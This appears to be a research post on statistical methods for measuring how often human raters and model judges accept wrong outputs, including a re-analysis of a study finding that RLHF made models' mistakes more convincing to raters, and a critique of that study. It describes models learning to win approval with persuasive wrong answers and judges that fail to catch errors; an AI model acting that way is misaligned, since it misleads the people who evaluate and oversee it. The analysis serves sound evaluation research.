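Discrepant analysis, a method used by microbiologists, re-checks both positive and negative results but still gives biased estimates. A laboratory compares a new test with an established but imperfect one and uses a third test to settle the cases where they disagree. Where they agree, it assumes that both are right. In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) criticised the use of this method to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia, for which the established test was bacterial culture. He showed that it makes the new test's sensitivity and specificity look too high, even if the third test is perfect.

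Suppose an automated checker also judges the 1,000 outputs of the running example. It accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Experts re-grade an output only if the raters and the checker disagree.

| Raters | Checker | Correct | Wrong | Re-graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 486 | 32 | No |
| Accept | Reject | 54 | 128 | Yes |
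| Reject | Accept | 54 | 48 | Yes |
| Reject | Reject | 6 | 192 | No |

With the checker as the only reference, the raters' false-positive rate would be 182/380, or 48%, and their false-negative rate 102/620, or 16%. Experts then correctly settle the 284 disagreements between the raters and the checker. But the analysis still counts 32 wrong outputs as correct because the raters and the checker both accepted them, and 6 correct outputs as wrong because both rejected them. The resulting false-positive rate is 128/374, or 34%, and the false-negative rate is 54/626, or 8.6%, compared with true rates of 40% and 10%.

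This method can also change the results only in the raters' favor, because every disagreement counts against them at first and re-grading can only clear them of mistakes. It never examines outputs on which the raters and the checker may have made the same mistake. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, objects on principle to giving a new test any part in deciding who has the disease. The FDA also treats the method as a problem, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on what goes wrong.

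The bias is worse if the checker and the raters accept the same wrong outputs. Suppose the checker still accepts 80 of the 400 wrong outputs, but all 80 are among the 160 that the raters accepted. The raters' false-positive rate would then appear to be 25% instead of 40%. This could easily happen in a study of exploitation, because training that makes wrong outputs more convincing to raters may also make them more convincing to another model or a second group of raters.

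PatchDiff, a coding study that Wu and colleagues discuss, also concentrated its manual review on disagreements. It generated tests to compare 877 passing patches with the original human fixes and found differences in behaviour for 260. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The error share among the inspected patches could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were incorrect. A patch that shared a fault with the human fix would not have shown up as a difference.

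*Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier (1998) with a solution, which is to use the third test on a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example with unrelated mistakes, experts who re-graded a tenth of the agreements would find, on average, about three wrong outputs among 52 that both judges had accepted, and usually one correct output or none among 20 that both had rejected. Multiplying these counts by ten would, on average, recover the missing 32 wrong outputs and 6 correct ones, and therefore the true rates of 40% and 10%.

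## Model judges calibrated against human labels

The automated checker in the last example could be a language model. Developers often have one model, the judge, accept or reject another model's outputs, because this costs far less than paying people. The judge takes the rater's place, and careful human labels serve as the reference grades. Developers usually want to estimate the judged model's true accuracy from the judge's approval rate, the share of outputs it accepts, and they need the judge's error rates to do this.

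### From approval rate to accuracy

Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways an output can win approval:

1. A judge accepts correct outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrong ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. So approval rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity).
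2. Collecting the terms that contain accuracy gives approval rate = accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).
3. Therefore accuracy = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge has the same error rates as the raters in the running example, the formula corrects its 70% approval rate to the true accuracy of 60%, as in the double-sampling example.

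The denominator is the share of correct outputs the judge accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Here it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so a one-point rise in accuracy raises the approval rate by half a point. The formula therefore doubles any change in the approval rate, including changes due to chance. If the denominator is zero, the judge accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so its approval rate can't be used to estimate accuracy.

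When the calibration sample is small, a single result in it can change the corrected estimate a lot. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's specificity came from another study, in which 31 of 32 women without HIV tested negative. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if that study had found no false positives and −1% if it had found two.

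### A calibration set and an honest interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula for language model judges. The judge grades a large test set, and both the judge and people grade a smaller calibration set. If the calibration set contains *m₁* correct outputs and *m₀* wrong ones, and the judge grades *n* test outputs, the variance of the corrected accuracy *θ* is approximately

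- [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m₀* + *θ*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m₁* ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where *p* is the approval rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Grading more test outputs shrinks only the first term. To keep small samples from producing overconfident intervals, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration rate, and about two of each to the approval rate. They also give a rule for dividing the calibration set between correct and wrong outputs, a problem much like dividing re-grades between accepted and rejected ones.

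In simulations with 1,000 test outputs, 200 calibration outputs and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw approval rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

Lee and colleagues then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often each of six models won. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. The correction didn't always improve the ranking. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw approval rates never put all six models in the right order, and the corrected rates did so in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw rates gave the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected rates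 in only 46%, because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the reduction in bias.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar loss of precision. The correction cut an apparent difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. If they came from the hurried raters in the running example, the estimate would be 70%, the raters' approval rate, instead of the true 60%, even with a perfectly calibrated judge.

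### A calibration set made of accepted outputs

A team may already have a pile of human-checked outputs and decide to calibrate the judge on those. If people mostly checked outputs that the judge had accepted, the calibration set has partial verification bias. This table shows what happens in the running example if people re-grade all 700 accepted outputs and a random share of the 300 rejected ones, and the team puts the naive rates into the formula:

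| Rejected outputs re-graded | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | undefined (division by zero) |
| 10% | 98.9% | 13.0% | −142% |
| 30% | 96.8% | 31.0% | 4% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 42.9% | 34% |
| All | 90% | 60% | 60% |

An accuracy of −142% is obviously impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below 0% or above 100% means no true accuracy could have produced that approval rate with those error rates. Some software removes this warning. Lee and colleagues' published code replaces impossible values with the nearest possible one, so for the second row it would report an accuracy of 0% with a 95% interval from 0% to 0%. The 34% is more misleading because it looks plausible.

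Weighting the re-graded outputs recovers the true sensitivity and specificity, and with these the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an accuracy of 60%. But the team could already have got that figure from the Begg–Greenes correction, so the formula is useful mainly for outputs that nobody has labelled.

### Judges that accept almost everything

Real judges can be much worse at catching wrong outputs than the raters in the running example. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their false-positive rates were above 75%.

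Overall agreement with human labels hides the judge's low specificity. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted every comment would have been right more than 92% of the time. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, that is 0.21, so any error in the approval rate is multiplied almost fivefold.

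Combining judges helped only slightly. The best voting rule rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges objected, but it caught just 31% of the invalid comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge, so no voting rule could have caught them.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, a batch of conversations in which a judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. With an approval rate of 100%, the formula estimates the model's accuracy at 100% or more for any judge that is better than chance, so it can't recover any of the defects.

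### When labels are better spent without a judge

If people have to label outputs anyway, they could label a random sample and report the share that is correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with using the labels for calibration. It used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which adds images. The "human" labels came from the answer keys.

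For direct labelling, they grouped each model's answers by its stated confidence, drew a random sample from every group and weighted the results by group size. The models were often overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because confidence only determines the groups. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points, because it left too few labels for the large groups.

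For the other approach, eight models judged one another's answers on each benchmark, giving 56 pairs. Calibrating the judge required fewer labels than simple random labelling in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Even this comparison favours the judges, because it leaves out the effort of finding enough correct and wrong answers to calibrate on. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, while a judge that accepted every answer would have been right on 80.5%. Calibrating Claude Sonnet 5 on those answers would take four times as many labels as simple random labelling.

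Lee and colleagues found much the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough to reduce the number of human labels needed. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to do so.

### Prediction-powered inference

Both comparisons assume the Rogan–Gladen formula, which makes poor use of human labels on outputs from the model under study. It uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the share of labelled outputs that are correct, which is direct evidence of the model's accuracy.

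Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's approval rate using human labels on a random sample of the model's outputs. The analyst measures how far the judge's approval rate on the sample exceeds the share that people call correct, then subtracts this gap from the approval rate on all outputs. In the running example, the judge accepts 70 outputs in a typical random sample of 100, and 60 of the 100 are correct. Subtracting the 10-point gap from the judge's 70% approval rate on all outputs gives an estimate of 60%. On average the method gives the right answer however bad the judge is, because it measures the judge's net error directly.

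The Begg–Greenes correction can also estimate accuracy. It uses separate shares of correct outputs for accepted outputs (77.1% here) and rejected outputs (20%), instead of one overall gap. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call an estimator of this form "impute-then-average" and prove that it is the most precise of the methods they compare when samples are large. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts the weight given to the judge, matches that precision for accept-or-reject verdicts.

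Suppose the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs and people label a random sample. To estimate accuracy with a standard error of 3 points in the running example, the methods need roughly these numbers of labels:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Labels alone, without a judge | 267 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 667 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 233 |
| Begg–Greenes or PPI++ | 190 |

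So the same judge can increase or reduce the number of human labels needed, depending on the formula. These savings may not hold in small samples. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of Chatbot Arena models, using human votes on about 40 to 50 comparisons as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 for PPI++, but the votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points.

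Unlike Begg–Greenes, ordinary prediction-powered inference doesn't correct for choosing which outputs to label based on the judge's verdict. If people label all 700 accepted outputs and 30 of the rejected ones, the judge has accepted 700 of the 730 and people call 546 correct. The judge's acceptance rate therefore appears to exceed accuracy by 21 points, and the estimated accuracy is 49%. Chen and colleagues point to inverse-probability weighting as a fix, which returns the estimate to 60%.

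The two methods also estimate different quantities. Prediction-powered inference, as used here, estimates the model's accuracy, whereas a study of exploitation requires the false-positive rate. If accuracy is 60% and the approval rate is 70%, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. The analyst can estimate it from the labelled sample, but only by breaking the sample down by verdict, as Begg–Greenes does.

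### What carries over to a new model

Labelling a fresh sample for every new model is expensive, so teams may want to reuse an old calibration. Whether this works depends on which quantity they reuse. The error share among accepted outputs changes with the model's accuracy, as the earlier example of a weaker model showed, and so does the gap that prediction-powered inference subtracts. Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula.

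The table applies the calibration from the running example to three other models. The first is that weaker model. The second is the further-trained model from earlier, which is wrong half as often as the original, but the judge accepts 60% of its wrong outputs instead of 40%. The third is no more accurate than the original, and the judge also accepts 60% of its wrong outputs.

| New model | True accuracy | Approval rate | Rogan–Gladen | Begg–Greenes | Prediction-powered inference |
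|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 55% | 30% | 51% | 45% |
| Better, with more convincing errors | 80% | 84% | 88% | 68% | 74% |
| No better, with more convincing errors | 60% | 78% | 76% | 65% | 68% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right for the weaker model, where only accuracy has changed. It is the worst of the three corrections in the last row, where the approval rate rose by eight points although the model had not improved. The formula doubled that rise, giving an apparent improvement of 16 points.

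Sensitivity and specificity therefore carry over only if the new model's errors are as easy to spot as the old one's, and its correct outputs as easy to recognise. Researchers often have to assume this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The calibration set was built around AI reviews, so applying the error rates measured on it to pairs of human reviewers required what the paper calls a "plausible but untested assumption".

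Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the assumption can fail badly even when nobody has trained a model to score well with the judge. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer, so it may have rejected some of Gemma's correct answers because the explanations were thin.

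Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw approval rates put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using each model's own error rates gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with fresh labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though it overstated the lead at about 15 points.

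Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge separates correct from wrong answers equally well for two models before using one calibration for both. This check can miss differences that matter. On mathematics questions, the check showed no clear difference and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction estimated Gemma's accuracy to be 9 points lower than the other model's, with an interval that excluded zero.

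Jain, Ahmed and colleagues assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model, which they call a strong assumption. Their results give it some support. After calibrating on five models, they could predict the share of valid comments from the sixth to within 1.2 points on average. However, five of the six models had similar shares, between 92.8% and 95.4%, and guessing each model's share from the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points.

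Reusing a judge's old error rates in a study of exploitation assumes that the effect under study is absent. Training that exploits a judge raises the judge's false-positive rate, as Wen and colleagues found RLHF did for human raters. A correction that uses the old rate then counts the newly accepted wrong outputs as improvement.

The old calibration can still help if the team has another measure of accuracy, such as a full set of software tests. Suppose tests show that the third model in the table is still right 60% of the time, but the judge's approval rate has risen from 70% to 78%. If the judge still accepts 90% of correct outputs, it must now accept 60% of wrong ones, up from 40%. Even if it now accepts every correct output, those account for only 60 of the 78 points. The other 18 must come from the 40% of outputs that are wrong, which makes the false-positive rate 45%. So, apart from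 sampling error, the judge must have become more likely to accept wrong outputs.

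## An RLHF experiment with reference grades for every output

Partial verification bias cannot arise if every output has a reference grade, because raters' verdicts don't affect which outputs get one. Wen and colleagues had such grades when they tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with an answer key, so they knew which outputs were wrong before any rater saw them.

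### Two tasks with an answer key

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

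Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated the answers to the questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten computer science and engineering students rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own inputs. Raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. They stated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection.

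Wen and colleagues ran RLHF three times with different rewards. For the questions, one reward model predicted people's judgments of similar arguments (the "task-specific" reward) and another predicted users' votes on Chatbot Arena (the "general" reward). For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

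| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false-positive rate as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The 24.1-point increase is a relative increase of 59%.

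Raters were as careful with the trained model's outputs as with the original model's. They used the full three minutes on questions from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). They found its made-up evidence more convincing and its programs harder to read. One wrong program passed all four tests that a rater wrote for it, but only 27% of the APPS tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved and the false-positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

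*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF made four kinds of misleading language more common while raising the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. Both percentages describe ratings, so neither is a false-positive rate.

### Choosing questions by correctness

Wen and colleagues gave raters 250 questions in each setting. On 200 of them, the model had been either right both before and after training or wrong both times, with the two kinds balanced. On the other 50, it had been right only before or only after training. The researchers reweighted the verdicts so that the rates of correctness, approval and mistaken verdicts would reflect ordinary questions.

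This sampling is the reverse of re-grading by verdict. It depends on whether an output is correct, and it distorts a different set of rates. Suppose researchers take 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs at random from the running example. Raters accept 90 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so both error rates come out right, at 40% for false positives and 10% for false negatives. But the error share among accepted outputs is 40/130, or 31%, instead of 22.9%. Counting each correct output six times and each wrong one four times restores it:

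- (40 × 4) / (90 × 6 + 40 × 4) = 160/700 = 22.9%

Sampling by correctness therefore suits a study of rater error, but only researchers who already have the reference grades can do it.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the rate could rise merely because training had corrected the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. This restriction leaves only about 100 questions in each setting, so the change in the rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are still unlikely to be due to chance. They also compared each rater's share of mistaken verdicts on the two models. That share rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings, with p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049.

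### What the accepted outputs alone would have shown

If experts had graded only the outputs that raters accepted, the comparison on questions the model got wrong both before and after training could not have shown any change. Placing a question in that group requires grades for both outputs, and any output that raters rejected would have no grade. The only questions left would be those where raters accepted both wrong outputs. The false-positive rate on those questions is 100% before and after training, so the measured increase would be zero instead of 24 points.

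A small change to the plan would save part of the result. If experts graded both outputs whenever raters accepted either, they would find every accepted wrong output in the group. The size of the group would remain unknown, but it is the same before and after training, so it cancels out of the ratio of the two false-positive rates, as it does when two groups of raters judge the same outputs. The experts' grades would then show that the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.59, 1.50 or 1.62, depending on the setting, but not what the rate was before or after training. On QuALITY this would take no extra grading, because each question has only two answers and learning which one is right grades both outputs.

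Correctness and the share of mistaken verdicts would also disappear, since both depend on rejected outputs. The approval rate would survive because it needs no reference grades. So would the accepted-and-wrong rate, which Wen and colleagues do not report but which follows from their other figures:

1. Mistaken verdicts are either accepted-and-wrong or rejected-and-correct, so mistaken share = accepted-and-wrong + rejected-and-correct.
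2. Approval and correctness both include the correct outputs that raters accept, so approval − correctness = accepted-and-wrong − rejected-and-correct.
3. Adding the two equations gives accepted-and-wrong = (mistaken share + approval − correctness) / 2.

With the general reward, the accepted-and-wrong rate rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points. If correctness stayed exactly level in the other two settings, the changes were:

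| Change, in points | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and wrong | +11 | +9 | +14 |
| Rejected and correct | +5 | −2 | 0 |

With the task-specific reward, raters also rejected more correct answers than before. They were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A study of only accepted outputs would have missed the increase in wrongly rejected answers.

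A full table for the general reward requires two more numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put correctness at about 52% before training and 50% after. If the initial false-positive rate of 46.7% held for all wrong answers, 1,000 answers would divide roughly as follows:

| | Correct, before | Wrong, before | Correct, after | Wrong, after |
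|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 336 | 224 | 337 | 317 |
| Rejected | 184 | 256 | 165 | 181 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 502 | 498 |

Before training, raters accepted 65% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones. Afterwards they accepted 67% and 64%, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The false-positive rate across all wrong answers rose by about 17 points, less than the 23.5 points on questions the model got wrong both times. In programming, where about 65% of programs were wrong, the same calculation gives a rise of about 22 points, a little more than the published 18.3. The false-positive rate therefore rises whichever set of wrong outputs is compared, but the size of the rise depends on the set.

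In this table, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 40% to 48%. Experts who graded only accepted answers would have noticed that something had got worse, though they would have been lucky that the model's accuracy hardly changed.

### A doubled false-positive rate and the same error share

RLHF usually aims to make a model more accurate, and greater accuracy can hide the change in the raters' errors. Suppose the running example describes the outputs and ratings before training. After training, 750 of the 1,000 outputs are correct and 250 are wrong, and raters accept 675 of the correct outputs and 200 of the wrong ones.

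| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 600 | 750 |
| Accepted outputs | 700 | 875 |
| False-positive rate | 160/400 = 40% | 200/250 = 80% |
| False-negative rate | 60/600 = 10% | 75/750 = 10% |
| Error share among accepted outputs | 160/700 = 22.9% | 200/875 = 22.9% |
| Accepted-and-wrong rate | 16% | 20% |
| Naive false-positive rate (all accepted, a tenth of rejected) | 160/184 = 87% | 200/205 = 98% |

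Raters now accept wrong outputs twice as often, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong has not changed. Accepted wrong outputs rose by a quarter, from 160 to 200, and so did accepted correct ones, from 540 to 675. An auditor who tracked only this error share would report that raters were performing as well as before.

The accepted-and-wrong rate is more useful here. It equals the share of outputs that are wrong multiplied by the false-positive rate. If it rises by a quarter and the model has not become less accurate, the false-positive rate must have risen by at least a quarter. The false-positive rate actually doubled, but experts who grade only accepted outputs can't calculate that. Even to establish the minimum increase, they need some other reason to believe that accuracy has not fallen.

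A fall in the accepted-and-wrong rate settles nothing, as the earlier example in which training halved the number of wrong outputs showed.

The naive false-positive rate rises by only 11 points in the new example because it was already close to 100%. Expressed as odds, the naive estimate rises sixfold, from 160:24 to 200:5, and the true odds also rise sixfold, from 160:240 to 200:50. The increases match only if experts re-grade the same fraction of rejected outputs both times. If they re-graded a tenth of the rejected outputs before training and all of them after it, the naive rate would fall from 87% to 80% while the true rate doubled. The second naive estimate also rests on only five wrong rejected outputs, so chance could change it a lot.

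A random sample of rejected outputs would detect the change easily. Suppose experts re-grade all the accepted outputs and 60 random rejected ones, both before and after training. After training, they would on average find 24 wrong outputs among the 60. That scales up to 50 among all 125 rejections, which gives the correct false-positive rate of 80%. The standard error of the difference between the two false-positive rates is about 4 percentage points, and the true increase is 40 points.

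Some experiments avoid the problem by fixing the model's accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses "false trust" for the error share, the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. The AI system was right exactly half the time, so we can convert the error share into a false-positive rate. When participants saw arguments both for and against an answer, they judged 57.3% of answers correct, and 40.9% of those were wrong. Wrong answers that participants accepted therefore made up 23.4% of all answers. Since 50% of all answers were wrong, the false-positive rate was 23.4/50, or 47%.

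### When training removes the obvious mistakes

Even a correctly measured rise in the false-positive rate does not prove exploitation. In the example, training reduces the number of wrong outputs from 400 to 250. If training had only corrected 150 outputs that raters were already rejecting, raters would still accept the same 160 wrong outputs. The false-positive rate would rise from 40% (160/400) to 64% (160/250), although no output had become more persuasive.

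Correcting mistakes can't explain the whole increase, because raters accepted 160 wrong outputs before training and 200 after. At least 40 of the 200 must be new, either because a wrong output became more convincing or because a wrong one that raters accept replaced a correct one. So the accepted-and-wrong rate provides information that the false-positive rate doesn't, even when experts have graded every output.

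Comparing only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training separates the two effects. Suppose the model got 250 questions wrong after training, all of which it had also gotten wrong before, and raters had accepted its original wrong answers to 130 of them.

| Questions the model originally got wrong | Number | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by training | 150 | 30 (20%) | n/a |
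| Still wrong | 250 | 130 (52%) | 200 (80%) |
| All | 400 | 160 (40%) | n/a |

Of the 40-point rise in the false-positive rate, 12 points come from removing mistakes that were easier to spot, and the other 28 from raters accepting more wrong answers to the same questions. Wen and colleagues' published rates correspond to the second figure, so they are the right ones to use in arguing that a model has become better at producing wrong answers that people accept.

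The first effect seems to occur in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites work showing that stronger models make errors that are harder for verifiers to detect. In Zhang's own experiment, a test suite replaced the rater. Three small coding models trained for 400 steps on Python exercises and earned a reward when a program passed the exercise's original tests, of which there were about three on average. Zhang then used about a hundred stricter tests per exercise as the reference. For two of the models, programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones were as common later in training as at the start. For the third, they became less common. The models were already writing the same kinds of wrong program before training.

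Zhang takes this to mean that training selected errors that already existed, and sees no sign that the models learned to exploit the tests. The evidence from untrained models supports that interpretation better than the steady frequency does, because if wrong programs that pass remain the same share of all programs while fewer programs are wrong, the false-positive rate has risen. Zhang also audited all 2,821 apparent false positives from one model and could confirm a real fault in only about 48% of them, so the stricter tests were evidently an imperfect reference.

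### Harder tasks with the same raters

The measures based on accepted outputs can also raise a false alarm when the model is weaker, as in the earlier example, or when the tasks are harder. Suppose the tasks get harder and the model, without any further training, gets only 450 of 1,000 outputs right. If raters make errors at the same rates as before, they accept 405 correct outputs and 220 wrong ones.

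| | Running example | Trained, error share unchanged | Trained, half as many wrong outputs | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 70% | 87.5% | 84% | 62.5% |
| Error share among accepted outputs | 22.9% | 22.9% | 14.3% | 35.2% |
| Accepted-and-wrong rate | 16% | 20% | 12% | 22% |
| Naive false-positive rate | 87% | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| True false-positive rate | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

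The error share is highest in the one new case where raters are no easier to fool, and is unchanged or lower in the two where they are easier to fool. The approval rate rises in both trained cases, but it would also rise if training simply made the model better. The naive false-positive rate is far too high in all four cases but still ranks them correctly. The ranking is correct only because experts re-graded a random tenth of the rejected outputs in every case, and anyone who knows that fraction can calculate the true rate instead.

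Real raters may not be equally accurate on harder tasks, so even the false-positive rate can change without the model exploiting them. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once tasks ran past 16 steps, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that a long task was finished. A comparison before and after training should therefore use the same tasks and give raters the same time limits and information. Wen and colleagues did this by asking both versions of the model the same questions.

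### The dispute over what caused the increase

Chandna and colleagues, in a critique on the ICLR 2026 blog track, accept that optimising for human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. They dispute that this experiment shows it happening under ordinary RLHF. They found that the published code cut the QuALITY passages to about a tenth of their usual length before showing them to the model in training. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened passage no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all.

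A model in that position can rarely work out the right answer, and its reward model can't check its answers, so arguing more persuasively is about the only way left to earn a higher reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for raters to read.

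Researchers tried to repeat one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while correctness fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the full passages, and had Llama reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. The model learned little, but correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the choice of model or prompts may also have contributed to the original fall in correctness. They did not repeat the other two settings in corrected form, or the human study in any setting.

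Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to match real raters, who can't check a long text in a few minutes. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The first point is a fair defence of a reward model with limited information, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, since raters' lack of time doesn't stop the model from reading the whole passage. The original paper described its method as standard RLHF and did not mention the shortening, so I think the critique substantially weakens the paper's claim about what ordinary training does.

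Raters judged both models' outputs under the same conditions, and the answer key showed which outputs were wrong. Raters accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong outputs, compared with 41.0% of the earlier model's. A fault in the training code changes the explanation for that increase, and probably how large an increase to expect elsewhere, but it does not make either figure a miscalculation. A study that had re-graded only accepted outputs would have left open both whether the rate rose and why.

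The corrected run measured correctness and reward but involved no raters, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Wrong answers fell from 51% of the total to 28%. If raters had accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, as in the original study, they could have accepted 85% of the wrong answers after training without increasing the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted. To find out, people would need to judge answers from before and after the corrected run, including answers to questions the model got wrong both times.
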